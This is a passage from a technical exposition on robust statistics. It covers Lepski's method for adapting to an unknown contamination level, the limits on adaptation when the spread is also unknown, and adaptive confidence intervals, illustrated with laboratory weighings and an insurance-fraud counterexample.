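The rule detects bad readings only when they move an estimate by more than f, which includes an allowance for noise. The laboratory allows close to three standard errors, or about 0.3 grams for 100 readings and 0.03 grams for 10,000. With 10,000 readings, the rule lets the estimates at 5% and 2% differ by up to 0.22 grams. If the bad readings are 10 grams too high, the estimates differ by 0.25 grams, so the rule rejects 2% and keeps 5%. With 100 readings, the limit is 0.76 grams, and the rule will usually accept the estimate at 2% and report a weight 0.36 grams too high. If the bad readings are 100 grams too high, the rule rejects 2%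 at either sample size.

Lepski's method also does not remove bias that the estimates at all levels share. With the display stuck at 52 grams, it would be barely more accurate than Jaeckel's rule, since the mean, the trimmed means and the median in that example differ by at most 0.07 grams. But the method guarantees only an error comparable to f(ε), and 10% contamination can shift a trimmed mean by 0.21 grams even when the user knows the level.

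With 100 readings and 5% contamination, the guarantee for the selected trimmed mean is three times 0.41, or about 1.2 grams. The rank argument gives the median a margin of about 0.4 grams without any selection. Kotekal and Gao call adaptation trivial in Huber's model for this reason. Selection is worthwhile when no estimator like the median exists, or when the known ones take too long to compute.

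Published constants can be far too large for use. In Depersin and Lecué's theorem, K is the number of blocks into which the user divides N observations, and the bound for a single coordinate with standard deviation 1 is

808·(1200/√N + √(1200K/N)).

With a million observations, the first term alone is about 970 standard deviations, so the rule could only reject estimates more than 1,900 standard deviations apart. Depersin and Lecué say that they did not try to optimize these constants. Dalalyan and Minasyan prove that their bound holds for some constant but do not give its value. Anyone who wants to run either procedure has to find a realistic f another way. They could simulate the estimator under the worst contamination they can think of, but the guarantee would then depend on the quality of the simulation.

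Most bounds also scale with the spread of the sound data. A laboratory that takes its standard deviation to be half the true value halves f, and so has the same problem as with f(β) = β/2. Depersin and Lecué's estimator does not need the spread when the user fixes the number of blocks, but selecting that number requires it. If the spread is the same in every direction, Dalalyan and Minasyan can compute their estimator without knowing it, but the radii of their balls still depend on it. When the covariance is entirely unknown, they require an upper bound σ_max on the standard deviation in any direction. The error is then of order σ_max(√(p/n) + √ε), so an overcautious σ_max makes the estimate proportionally less accurate.

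Sometimes f depends on the quantity the user wants to estimate. Jain and colleagues give the example of a random network in which any two of n nodes are linked with probability p, and an adversary controls all the links of some nodes. The error bound for p contains p(1 − p), so they first run the estimator at β_max to get a rough value of p, then use a slightly generous version of this value to compute f at all levels. The extra error is of order (log n)/n^(3/2), which is negligible unless the network is almost empty or almost complete and the contamination is also very low.

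This works because the cautious run is already accurate enough to determine f to within a constant factor. Jain and colleagues show that agreement is not always a sufficient guide when two parameters are unknown.

### The method in robust mean estimation

Dalalyan and Minasyan use the method to estimate a mean with many coordinates under adversarial contamination. Their estimator starts from the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the observations. In each round, it chooses weights for the observations that make the largest variance in any direction small, then recomputes the average with these weights. The assumed level β determines the number of rounds and caps each weight at 1/((1 − β)n).

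For ε below about 0.28, the error when ε is known is at most a constant times √(p/n) + ε√log(1/ε). The selected estimator's bound is three times as large, so it achieves the same rate. Dalalyan and Minasyan test whether the balls have a common point but report the estimate at the last level where one exists, so their factor is 3 instead of 2.

The grid also limits how much contamination the theorem covers. The true contamination level must lie below some level on the grid, and the highest grid level is one step under 0.28. If each level is half the previous one, the theorem covers contamination up to about 14%. If each level is 0.9 times the previous one, it covers up to about 25%, but with 10,000 observations in ten dimensions the search takes about 33 runs instead of five.

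In Depersin and Lecué's version, the user assumes a number of blocks, K. A larger K tolerates more outliers, because each outlier can spoil only one block, but the error bound grows with √K. The search starts with every observation as its own block and halves K at each step. Each halving takes little computation, because the user gets the new block means by averaging the old ones in pairs. The theorem requires 300 blocks per outlier when the number of outliers is known, and 600 when the procedure selects K, because the halving grid may miss the ideal K by a factor of up to two. There cannot be more blocks than observations, so the adaptive guarantee covers contamination of at most 1 in 600. That limit comes from the same unoptimized constants, so it is a poor guide to how the procedure behaves at 5% contamination.

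This theorem assumes only that the uncontaminated observations have finite variance, and the contamination part of the error is of order √ε. Minsker and Ndaoud's search over k has the same purpose but uses the spread within the blocks. Depersin and Lecué compare the resulting estimates, which requires no theory about what a contaminated block looks like.

The method can gain more in Kotekal and Gao's problem. Most of their n test statistics come from one normal distribution, whose center and spread the user wants to estimate. Up to k others come from normal distributions with the same spread and arbitrary centers. The median attains the rate k/n, as it does in Huber's model. An estimator that uses the normal shape of the contaminated statistics improves on this rate by a factor that grows slowly with n, of order √log(k²/n) for moderate k, but it requires k. The selection rule intersects intervals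 over all values of k and attains the faster rate without knowing k.

The spread is also unknown here, so Kotekal and Gao start with a pilot estimate of it that is correct to within a constant factor, and widen the intervals by that factor. They then use the same method to select k again and estimate the variance more accurately.

The mean-shift algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues handles this kind of contamination in many dimensions. Here too the bad points have the same spread as the good ones, and the error can shrink to zero as the sample grows. Their basic algorithm does not require ε as an input as long as ε is at most 0.49. They need Lepski's method only when ε is closer to one half, where the error bound depends on the unknown gap between ε and one half.

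The proof uses only distances, so Lepski's method also works for estimates that aren't numbers or lists of numbers. In *Robust Topological Inference in the Presence of Outliers* (2022), Vishwanath, Sriperumbudur and colleagues estimate the shape of a cloud of points, such as how many separate pieces and loops it has. A few stray points can create false pieces or fill in a loop. Their estimator divides the data into blocks, measures the distance from any given location to the nearest data point in each block, and takes the median of these distances. They choose the number of blocks by Lepski's method and prove that the result still converges to the true shape.

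### Why selection loses full efficiency

When ε is known, Dalalyan and Minasyan's estimator is asymptotically efficient. Its worst-case error approaches that of the ordinary mean on clean data, with no extra factor, if ε√log(1/ε) becomes small compared with √(p/n). They list this as the only property the estimator loses when Lepski's method selects the contamination level, because the factor 3 multiplies the whole bound, including the part due to sampling noise.

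A sharper proof would not restore full efficiency, because the loss comes from the rule itself. Full efficiency allows extra error of only a small fraction of a standard error, but the rule accepts estimates that differ by up to f(β) + f(β′), and each f must be several standard errors wide for the bounds to hold with high probability. An adversary who knows the rule can place a few bad readings so that an estimate from too low a level is off by one or two standard errors and still passes. A smaller f would catch this, but it would also reject good estimates more often.

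On clean data the loss can be tiny, because all the levels usually agree and the rule reports the estimate at the lowest level. In the laboratory's grid, that estimate is the trimmed mean with 2% cut from each end, which has an efficiency of about 99%. The loss is larger when some readings are bad but not bad enough to make the levels disagree, as in the 100 weighings with five readings 10 grams too high.

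### What the selected level says about ε

β̂ can be far below the contamination level ε, so it is not a reliable estimate of it. In the second example, β̂ was 0.025 and ε was 0.05. If the bad readings look like good ones, the estimates at all levels agree and the rule selects the lowest level on the grid, however many readings come from the faulty scale.

The selected level β̂ gives another lower confidence bound on the contamination level ε, but no upper bound. If ε were no higher than the grid level just below β̂ and the bounds held, that lower level would have passed and the rule would have chosen it. So ε is above that level with the stated probability. In the first example, where the rule kept 0.05, the user can conclude that ε exceeds 0.025.

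For the same reason, the method yields no error bar. The error is guaranteed to be at most 3f(ε), but the user cannot compute this bound without knowing ε. Substituting β̂ for ε can give a number that is too small. In the second example, 3f(β̂) is 0.075, but the reported value was off by 0.125.

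## When the spread is unknown as well

Lepski's method requires an error bound, which usually depends on the spread of the uncontaminated data. If the user knows neither ε nor the spread, then for some kinds of data no method can match the accuracy possible when the user knows either one.

### Either number is enough

If the sound data may follow any distribution with a finite variance σ², the best possible error is of order σ√ε. According to Jain and colleagues, a user who knows either ε or σ can achieve this error by simple trimming.

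A user who knows ε can take the trimmed mean that cuts a share ε of the readings from each end. Suppose a share q of the readings is bad but survives the cut at the upper end. At most ε − q of the share removed there was bad, so at least a share q of sound readings lay farther out than the survivors. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean, implies that the nearest of those sound readings is at most about σ/√q from the mean. The surviving bad readings therefore move the average by at most about q·σ/√q = σ√q, which is no more than σ√ε. Cutting sound readings from the tails adds an error of the same order.

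A user who knows σ repeatedly deletes the reading farthest from the average of the remaining readings, and stops when the mean squared deviation of the remaining readings is at most a fixed multiple of σ². As with other stopping rules based on variance, the bad readings that remain can move the average by at most order σ√ε.

### One data set, two explanations

Jain and colleagues prove by a counterexample that a user who knows neither the contamination level nor the spread cannot match this. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies and wants to know the average true cost per policy. Nine in ten cost nothing this year, and each of the others led to a $21,000 claim. The claims may all be genuine, or they may all be fraudulent, in which case every policy's true cost is zero.

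| | All claims fraudulent | All claims genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination level ε | 10% | 0 |
| Standard deviation σ of the true costs | $0 | $6,300 |
| True average cost | $0 | $2,100 |
| σ√ε | $0 | $0 |
| Estimate by a user who knows ε | $0 | $2,100 |
| Estimate by a user who knows σ | $0 | $2,100 |

An insurer who knows either number can get the exact answer in both cases. An insurer who knows neither sees the same data in both cases and must give the same answer. The best compromise is $1,050, which is wrong by $1,050 either way, and data from more policies would not reduce this error.

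The proof allows the estimator an error of Cσ√ε plus a fixed tolerance, here $1,000. C can be arbitrarily large, because σ is zero in one case and ε is zero in the other, so Cσ√ε is zero in both. The estimate must be at most $1,000 if the claims are fraudulent and at least $1,100 if they are genuine. With these figures, the estimator misses its target only narrowly. If each claim were for $210,000, however, the two true averages would be $21,000 apart.

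A contamination level of exactly 10% suffices in Huber's model, but Jain and colleagues set it slightly higher because their adversary alters a finite sample, in which the number of genuine claims varies by chance. With 10,000 policies, that number has a standard deviation of 30, so a level of 11% is nearly always enough.

The fraud case doesn't depend on the spread being zero. If ordinary costs vary by $1,000 from policy to policy, σ√ε is about $320, still far less than the gap of $2,100.

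If the insurer is sure that ε is at most 10%, it can still protect itself by cutting 10% from each end. Its error is then at most of order σ√0.1, whatever σ is. But it loses the benefit of having clean data: when all the claims are genuine, its estimate is $0, which is wrong by $2,100, close to σ√0.1 = $1,990.

### Why agreement no longer selects an answer

Lepski's rule works because the possible levels can be ordered from smallest to largest. The level it selects is never above the true one, so the rule has compared the estimates at those two levels. When the contamination level and spread are both unknown, a setting is a pair of assumed values, and it is valid if both are at least as large as the true ones. Some pairs cannot be ordered, because one has the higher level and the other has the larger spread.

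Jain and colleagues reduce the problem to four settings, in which each unknown is either 0 or 1.

| Setting | Estimate | Error bound, if valid | Larger settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | none |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 0) | any value | 0 | all three |

The printed list in their note gives the index (1, 1) twice. The arbitrary estimate belongs to (0, 0).

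The estimates at (0, 1) and (1, 0) each differ by 1 from the estimate at (1, 1), which is just within the allowed difference, so both settings pass. The answer must be exactly 1 if (0, 1) is the true setting and exactly −1 if (1, 0) is, but the rule never compares these two settings because neither is larger than the other. The setting (0, 0) cannot resolve the conflict, because its estimate would have to equal both 1 and −1.

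The insurer faces the same choice. Assuming 10% fraud and no spread gives an estimate of $0, while assuming no fraud and a spread of $6,300 gives $2,100. Both estimates are compatible with the cautious setting of 10% fraud and a $6,300 spread, whose error bound is about $2,000 times a constant.

### What the normal shape provides

The insurer's puzzle cannot arise if the sound data are Gaussian, because no normal distribution has 90% of its mass at one point and the rest far away. Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.6745σ of its center, so a user can estimate σ by finding the distance from the center that contains half the readings and dividing it by 0.6745. If the center is known and the sample is large, 5% contamination changes this estimate by at most about 6%, and 10% contamination by at most about 13%, wherever the bad readings lie.

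A user estimating a single quantity does not need this step. According to Kotekal and Gao, the median's squared error is of order σ²(1/n + ε²) for any σ when ε is below one fifth. The median therefore adapts in rate to both the unknown spread and the unknown contamination level.

In large-scale testing, where the contaminated statistics have the same spread σ as the rest, the spread is easier to estimate than the center. Kotekal and Gao show that σ can be estimated consistently whenever fewer than half of the n statistics are contaminated. Estimating the center consistently also requires the gap between n/2 and the number of contaminated statistics to grow faster than √n. This is probably because the contaminated statistics also carry information about σ, but not about the center.

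With many coordinates, the spread can take the place of ε in Lepski's method. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Mean Estimation via Sum of Squares*, assume that ε is known and the spread of the Gaussian data is not. They proceed in four steps:

1. Take the median distance between pairs of observations as a rough guide to the spread.
2. Choose a range of candidate spreads around it.
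3. For each candidate, add artificial noise of that size to the data and estimate the mean.
4. Select a candidate by Lepski's rule.

When a candidate value for the spread is at least as large as the true spread, the error is at most about ε times the candidate, up to logarithmic factors. The rough estimate of the spread may be wrong by a power of the dimension, but this adds few candidates, since about 20 doublings cover a factor of a million.

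### Sparse vectors with unknown noise

In *Adaptive robust estimation in sparse vector model*, Comminges, Collier and colleagues (2018) study d observations Yᵢ = θᵢ + σξᵢ, where the noise ξᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1, and at most s of the θᵢ are nonzero. For estimating σ, the observations with nonzero θᵢ are outliers, and s/d is the contamination level. The values of s and σ and the shape of the noise distribution may all be unknown.

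The table gives the optimal rates for three targets: the vector θ, its length (the square root of the sum of the θᵢ²) and the variance σ². The noise is Gaussian, or has tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−(x/τ)ᵃ) or (τ/x)ᵃ for a fixed τ. Errors are in units of σ, or of σ² for the variance. log₊ is the larger of the logarithm and zero.

| Target | Gaussian noise | Exponential tails | Polynomial tails |
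|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, σ unknown | √(s·log(ed/s)) | √s·log(ed/s)^(1/a) | √s·(d/s)^(1/a) |
| Length, σ known | smaller of √(s·log(1 + √d/s)) and d^(1/4) | smaller of √s·log(ed/s)^(1/a) and d^(1/4) | smaller of √s·(d/s)^(1/a) and d^(1/4) |
| Length, σ unknown | larger of √(s·log(1 + √d/s)) and √(s/(1 + log₊(s²/d))) | √s·log(ed/s)^(1/a) | √s·(d/s)^(1/a) |
| Variance | larger of 1/√d and s/[d(1 + log₊(s²/d))] | larger of 1/√d and (s/d)·log(ed/s)^(2/a) | larger of 1/√d and (s/d)^(1−2/a) |

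When σ and the exact shape of the noise are both unknown, not knowing s, the number of nonzero entries, as well does not worsen the rate. Comminges and colleagues estimate the vector by balancing closeness to the data against a penalty on large entries, with the heaviest penalty on the largest entry, so they don't need to specify s in advance. The penalty requires only a rough value of σ, which they get from the median of block means of the squared observations. When few entries are nonzero, this median is almost certain to lie between 0.5σ² and 1.5σ². For Gaussian noise, the rate for estimating the vector is the same whether or not σ is known.

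The length is much more sensitive to σ. The sum of the squared observations is about the squared length plus dσ², so if σ is known, subtracting dσ² gives an estimate of the squared length. With 10,000 observations, a 1% error in σ² changes this estimate by 100σ², nearly as much as the chance variation in the sum. If 5% of the entries may be nonzero, no method can generally estimate σ² to within 1%. The next table uses the formulas with s/d = 5% and a = 2 for noise of unknown shape, and leaves out the constants.

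| What the user knows | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| σ and that the noise is Gaussian | 9.5 | 31 |
| σ only | 10 | 32 |
| That the noise is Gaussian, but not σ | 11 | 75 |
| Neither | 45 | 447 |

If σ is known, the shape of the noise hardly matters here. If σ is unknown, the error grows roughly in proportion to √d instead of d^(1/4), and knowing the shape reduces the error by only a logarithmic factor.

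The shape matters more for estimating σ² itself. If the shape is known exactly, the user can divide the median of the squared observations by the corresponding median for noise of that shape with variance 1, and the error is of order s/d or 1/√d, whichever is larger. The divisor is 0.455 for Gaussian noise but 0.240 for Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. A user who mistakes Laplace noise for Gaussian therefore underestimates σ² by 47% even without outliers.

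One could instead discard the s largest squares and divide the sum of the rest by d. This works without the exact shape but requires s. Discarding half the squares and doubling the result doesn't require s, but on clean Gaussian data it gives only 14% of σ². Comminges and colleagues prove that for some noise distributions its typical relative error is at least one eighth at any sample size. They instead estimate the vector first, subtract the estimate from the data and average the squared residuals, which reaches the optimal rate without s.

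The rate for polynomial tails shows how outliers can resemble noise. A share s/d of genuine noise may lie as far out as about (d/s)^(1/a) standard deviations. The user cannot tell whether observations that far out are noise or signal, and they account for (s/d)·(d/s)^(2/a) = (s/d)^(1−2/a) of the variance. Heavier tails (smaller a) make this ambiguity worse. At a = 2, the exponent is zero, so the error in σ² does not shrink however rare the outliers are. Jain and colleagues likewise assume little more than a finite variance in their counterexample.

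### Densities with unknown smoothness

In density estimation, the effects of the curve's unknown smoothness can be mistaken for those of contamination. Liu and Gao (2017), in *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data*, estimate the density f of the sound data at one point, such as how densely the laboratory's sound readings cluster at 50 grams. They measure smoothness by an index κ. At κ = 1 the density has a bounded slope, and at κ = 2 the slope changes at a bounded rate.

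The table gives the optimal squared errors up to constants. In the middle column, the bad readings also have a density, with smoothness κ′ and a value of at most m at the point of interest.

| What the user knows | Smooth contamination | Arbitrary contamination |
|---|---|---|
| ε and smoothness | largest of n^(−2κ/(2κ+1)), ε²·min(1, m)² and n^(−2κ′/(2κ′+1))·ε^(2/(2κ′+1)) | larger of n^(−2κ/(2κ+1)) and ε^(2κ/(κ+1)) |
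| Smoothness, but not ε | larger of n^(−2κ/(2κ+1)) and ε² | as above, with n/log n for n |
| ε, but not smoothness | as in the first row, with n/log n for n | as above, with n/log n for n |
| Neither | larger of (n/log n)^(−2κ/(2κ+1)) and ε² | no such rate exists |

If the contamination is smooth, not knowing ε increases the error only when few bad readings lie near the point where the density is estimated. A user who knows ε can divide the count of readings near 50 grams by the number of sound readings, n(1 − ε), but one who doesn't must divide by n. If ε is 5% and all the bad readings lie elsewhere, the estimated density is then 5% too low. Liu and Gao prove that no method can avoid an error of this order, even when ε is known to be one of two sufficiently different levels.

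Arbitrary contamination can do more damage, because all the bad readings may fall close to the point. If the user counts the readings within a distance h of it, the squared error is of order

1/(nh) + h^(2κ) + ε²/h².

The three terms come from sampling noise, averaging over a curved density, and bad readings concentrated in the window. Widening the window increases the curvature term and reduces the other two. A user can run Lepski's method from narrow windows upward if they know ε, which lets them calculate the two falling terms, or from wide windows downward if they know κ, which lets them calculate the rising term. Without either, they cannot calculate how far the estimates from valid windows may differ. Smooth contamination avoids this problem because narrowing the window does not increase the error it causes, and the user can judge the differences between estimates by the sampling noise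 alone.

No method can succeed with arbitrary contamination when both ε and κ are unknown. Suppose the laboratory's readings follow a normal curve except for a small triangular peak at 50 grams, 0.1 high and extending 0.1 grams on each side. The peak contains 1% of the readings. These may be bad readings added to a smooth density of 0.40, or the sound data may have a density of about 0.50 there. Any estimate of the sound data's density at 50 grams must be wrong by nearly 0.05 in one of these cases, regardless of the sample size.

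Rougher densities can have taller peaks. At smoothness κ̃, a genuine peak containing a share ε of the data can have a height of order ε^(κ̃/(κ̃+1)). When κ̃ is very small, this height barely falls as ε falls. An adaptive estimator must recover such a peak from clean data once the sample is large enough, so its estimate will also include the peak when the true density is smooth and the peak consists of bad readings. The error therefore exceeds any given power of ε for some small κ̃ and ε, which rules out every rate that depends only on n, ε and the true smoothness.

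Liu and Gao show that a lower bound on the smoothness κ is enough for a weaker guarantee. If the user runs the search from wide windows downward with this bound in place of κ, the error still tends to zero as n grows and ε shrinks, though presumably at the slower rate for a smoothness equal to the bound. With ε = 1%, the contamination part of the error would be of order 0.10 for a user who assumes κ = 1 and 0.05 for one who knows that κ = 2.

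When a single unknown parameter orders the possible settings, not knowing it usually increases the estimation error by a constant or logarithmic factor. With two unknowns, adaptation may be impossible if changes in either can have similar effects on the data. Learning one of them from outside the data removes the ambiguity, so ε can remain unknown if the spread is known. For example, a laboratory that does not know how many of its readings are bad can still measure the spread of its scale's readings by weighing one object repeatedly while somebody checks every reading.

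## Confidence intervals when the contamination level is unknown

The median's error bound depends on the contamination level ε, so a laboratory that does not know ε can compute the median of its weighings but cannot say how accurate that median is. For Gaussian data, an interval that is valid whether or not some readings are bad must be much longer than the usual interval for clean data. For some other distributions, such an interval never becomes short, however large the sample.

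### What an adaptive interval must guarantee

Let ε_max be the highest contamination level the user wants to allow for, which is 5% in the main result of Luo and Gao. An adaptive confidence interval contains the true value with at least 95% probability for every ε from zero to ε_max, every true value and every Q. Its length may depend on the data. The optimal length at a given ε is the smallest r for which some adaptive interval has length at most r with at least 95% probability whenever the contamination level is ε.

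Because the models for different contamination levels are nested, a low ε does not relax the coverage requirement and can only make the interval shorter. The conservative interval, which is the median plus or minus its margin at ε_max, is always valid, but it is equally long whether or not the data are clean. An adaptive interval is worth having if it is shorter than the conservative one when ε is below ε_max.

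*Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) describes the same obstacle for proportions, and *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* describes it for regression.

Luo and Gao explain why general-purpose methods do not solve the problem. Universal inference compares the likelihood of each candidate value with the likelihood of an estimate, but computing these likelihoods for contaminated data requires knowing ε and Q. Its robust version avoids this requirement, but it covers the value whose model lies closest to the contaminated data, which may not be the true weight.

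A method called HulC splits the data into groups, computes an estimate from each, and reports the range from the lowest to the highest. The range misses the true value only when every estimate errs in the same direction. With six groups, this happens just 3% of the time if each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But if 5% of 10,000 weight readings are far too high, the median of each group is too high about 98% of the time, and the range misses the true weight in almost nine cases out of ten. Using more and smaller groups would fix this, but the number required depends on ε, which is unknown.

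### The optimal length for Gaussian data

For Gaussian readings with a standard deviation of 1 and ε_max = 5%, Luo and Gao prove that the optimal length is of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

If the user knows ε, the interval's length is of order 1/√n + ε. When ε is zero, the second term of the adaptive length vanishes and 1/√(log n) remains. A laboratory with clean data therefore cannot report an interval of length of order 1/√n if it has to allow for 5% bad readings. Halving 1/√n takes four times as many readings, whereas halving 1/√(log n) means raising n to the fourth power, from 10,000 readings to 10¹⁶.

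### Building the interval from the tails

In Huber's model, at least 95% of the readings, on average, are sound. If the true weight were far above most of the data, many sound readings would fall in the upper tail. Bad readings can add to a tail but cannot remove sound readings from it. A thin upper tail therefore gives an upper bound on the true weight, and a thin lower tail gives a lower bound.

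Luo and Gao turn this into a formula. For a distance t, let p = 1 − Φ(t) be the share of clean readings that lie more than t above the center. The upper bound is found as follows:

1. Find the reading that a share 2p of the sample exceeds.
2. Subtract t, which gives an estimate of the center.
3. Add 2/t as a margin.

The lower bound is defined symmetrically. The interval contains the values that satisfy both bounds for every t from 1.6 up to the value at which p equals 1.36/√n. At t = 2, for example, p is 2.3%. In clean data centered on 50 grams, 4.6% of the readings exceed 51.69 grams, so the upper bound is 51.69 − 2 + 1 = 50.69 grams.

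The proof of coverage uses the same inequality as the median's bound. With 95% probability, the share of the sample above each point is within 1.36/√n of its expected value, for all points at once. Sound readings alone give an expected share of at least 0.95·[1 − Φ(t − 2/t)] above the point θ + t − 2/t, where θ is the true weight. Moving the threshold from t to t − 2/t multiplies the tail of the bell curve by at least e^(2 − 2/t²), which is at least 3.38 when t is 1.6 or more, so the expected share exceeds 3p. Sampling error can reduce it by at most 1.36/√n, which is no more than p in the allowed range. More than 2p of the sample therefore lies above θ + t − 2/t, and so does the reading from step 1. Subtracting t from that reading and adding 2/t gives a number above θ.

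To bound the length, let t_ε be the t at which p = ε + 1.36/√n. The share of readings above θ + t_ε is at most 2p, because sound readings contribute an expected share of at most p, bad readings at most ε, and sampling error at most 1.36/√n. The reading from step 1 is therefore no higher than θ + t_ε, and the upper bound is no higher than θ + 2/t_ε. By the same reasoning, the lower bound is at least θ − 2/t_ε, so the interval is at most 4/t_ε long. The laboratory does not need to know t_ε, because the interval satisfies the bounds at every t in the range. For small p, t_ε is roughly √(2 log(1/p)), which explains the logarithms in the optimal length.

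### Lengths in grams

The table gives the lengths of four 95% intervals for clean readings with a standard deviation of 1 gram.

| Interval | 10,000 readings | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, valid only for clean data | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| Median, with ε = 0 known | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| Median, allowing for 5% (conservative) | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Adaptive, guaranteed length 4/t₀ | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

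The figures for the adaptive interval are upper bounds. If the readings follow the bell curve exactly, the interval's formula gives 1.24 grams for 10,000 readings and 0.90 grams for a million. With fewer than about 600 readings, the range of t is empty, so the formula gives no value.

The conservative interval is shorter at all three sample sizes. The adaptive interval's length tends to zero, so it must eventually become shorter, but by the same formula that takes more than 10⁴⁰ readings. In theory it can be shorter by orders of magnitude, but no laboratory will ever collect enough data to benefit.

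The fault lies in the formula's generous constants, which make the proof short. A laboratory can instead apply the inequality behind the proof directly. It keeps every value θ for which

0.95·P(N(θ, 1) > x) ≤ (share of readings above x) + 1.36/√n

at every x, and which also satisfies the mirror-image condition for readings below x. The true weight passes all these conditions with 95% probability, for the same reason as before. Setting x equal to the sample median gives back the rank argument for the median, so the resulting interval is never longer than a conservative interval based on that argument. For samples that follow the bell curve exactly, the lengths in grams are:

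| Interval, allowing for 5% | 10,000 readings | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, by the rank argument | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| All thresholds x | 0.17 | 0.074 | 0.048 |

With a million clean readings, using the whole sample instead of only the median cuts the confidence interval's length by almost half, but the interval is still 19 times as long as the classical one. If 5% of the readings are far too heavy, the interval is 0.14 grams long, so the laboratory loses nothing by using the whole sample.

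### Why no interval can be much shorter

Luo and Gao prove the lower limit by treating confidence intervals as tests. A 95% interval amounts to testing every candidate value and rejecting those outside the interval. If two situations with different true weights produce nearly the same data, no test can separate them, and an interval that is valid in both must usually contain both weights.

Suppose the readings are clean and centered on zero. Could they instead be 95% sound readings centered on r, with 5% bad readings making up the difference? The bad readings would need the density

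20φ(x) − 19φ(x − r).

This is negative wherever φ(x − r)/φ(x) exceeds 20/19. The ratio equals e^(xr − r²/2), so it exceeds 20/19 for all large enough x, however small r is. If the center were at r, that region would have to contain more sound readings than it has readings of any kind.

A finite sample contains almost no readings that far out, so Luo and Gao ignore the sound readings more than t above their center when they derive the distribution of the bad ones. The resulting density is valid if r is at most about 0.051/t, where 0.051 is the logarithm of 1/0.95. The contaminated distribution then differs from the clean one by a probability of only 0.95·[1 − Φ(t)] per reading, which is too small to matter in a sample of n when t is of order √(log n).

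For a million readings, t = 5.32 is enough. The difference is then about 5 in 100 million per reading, so the probability of any event in the whole sample changes by at most 5 percentage points. At this t, r is 0.0096 grams. An interval that covers the true weight 95% of the time under contamination must contain r at least 90% of the time when the data are clean. By symmetry, it must also contain −r at least 90% of the time, so it contains both at least 80% of the time. Every adaptive interval is therefore at least 0.019 grams long in at least 80% of clean samples of this size. The interval that uses all thresholds is 0.074 grams long, so the best possible length is between 0.019 and 0.074 grams, and no adaptive interval can match the classical length of 0.004 grams.

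Real contamination makes the two situations harder to separate. If a share ε of the readings is bad, they can fill in the upper tail, which would otherwise be too thin for a center at r. Only the part of the tail that holds clearly more than a share ε of the data is then useful for separating them, and that part ends at about √(2 log(1/ε)) from the center. This limit accounts for the second term of the optimal length.

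### Laplace data and the shape of the tails

The Laplace distribution has the density ½e^(−|x − θ|). Shifting it by r never multiplies the density by more than e^r, even far out. If r is at most 0.051, the density that the bad readings need is therefore positive everywhere, and

0.95·Laplace(r, 1) + 0.05·Q = Laplace(0, 1)

holds exactly. An infinite sample could not separate the two situations. Every adaptive interval must contain both 0.051 and −0.051 at least 90% of the time when the data are clean and centered on zero, so it is at least 0.10 long at any sample size. Luo and Gao conclude that the conservative interval is optimal up to a constant. Here the constant is close to 1, because the rank argument gives the median an interval of length 0.108 in very large samples.

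The optimal interval length depends on how fast the density ratio f(x − r)/f(x) grows toward the tail. If the ratio grows without limit, as in the Gaussian case, readings far enough out can rule out any wrong center. If it stays bounded, contamination can fully account for a small shift. Luo and Gao derive the optimal length for several families, assuming that ε_max is a small constant. In the table, L stands for 1/log n + 1/log(1/ε).

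| Distribution of the sound readings | Order of the optimal length, ε unknown |
|---|---|
| Student's t | does not shrink |
| Laplace | does not shrink |
| Gaussian | L^(1/2) |
| Density proportional to exp(−\|x\|^β), β above 1 | L^((β−1)/β) |
| Density proportional to exp(−1/(1−x²)^β) between −1 and 1 | L^((β+1)/β) |
| Average of k uniform variables | (1/n + ε)^(1/k) |

When ε is known, the interval's length is of order 1/√n + ε for all these shapes except a few whose center is unusually easy to estimate. The uniform distribution (k = 1) is one of these exceptions, and its interval length has the same order whether or not ε is known. If the true center were r higher than it appears from the data, about a share r of the readings would have to lie in a strip beyond the edge of the data. Finding that strip empty in a sample of a few times 1/r readings rules out a shift that large.

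Student's t distribution approaches the Gaussian as its degrees of freedom ν increase, and the part of the confidence interval's length that does not shrink with sample size is of order 1/√ν. With ν = 100 and ε_max = 5%, the length approaches about 0.02. One could rarely tell from a data set whether the errors are Gaussian or follow this t distribution, but the difference affects the interval only at sample sizes well beyond a million.

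### Stronger adversaries and an unknown spread

The intervals for Gaussian data use missing readings as evidence, so they fail against an adversary who can remove readings. Luo and Gao consider data whose distribution may differ from the sound one by up to ε in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A Gaussian centered on 50 grams differs by 5% from one centered on 50.125. When the data are clean and centered on 50, an interval that allows for 5% of this kind of contamination must therefore contain both 49.875 and 50.125 grams at least 90% of the time, which makes it at least 0.25 grams long. The conservative interval for the median is almost exactly that long, at 0.251 grams in very large samples. The choice between Huber's model and a stronger adversary determines whether adaptive intervals shrink at all,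 while for point estimates it mostly changes constants.

The spread, σ, matters as much. Luo and Gao prove that if the user knows σ only to within a factor of two, no adaptive interval for Gaussian data can shrink, whatever ε is. Substituting an estimate of σ can still do harm, even though the median absolute deviation has an error of order 1/√n + ε, much smaller than the interval's length. For example, a normal distribution centered on 50 grams with a standard deviation of 1 gram can also be a mixture of 95% sound readings, centered on 50.04 grams with a standard deviation of 0.99 grams, and 5% bad ones. A 1% uncertainty in σ is therefore enough to stop the interval from shrinking below 0.08 grams.

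A laboratory that ignores this can get a misleadingly short interval. Suppose it assumes a standard deviation of 1 gram but the true value is 0.98. Because the tails are thinner than it expects, the interval from all thresholds shrinks from 0.074 to about 0.009 grams on a million clean readings, and the laboratory gets no warning. If the true value is 0.9 grams, no candidate weight satisfies all the conditions, so the laboratory at least learns that its assumptions are wrong. The conservative interval hardly changes in either case. For an ordinary laboratory, that stability is probably more useful than a shorter interval.

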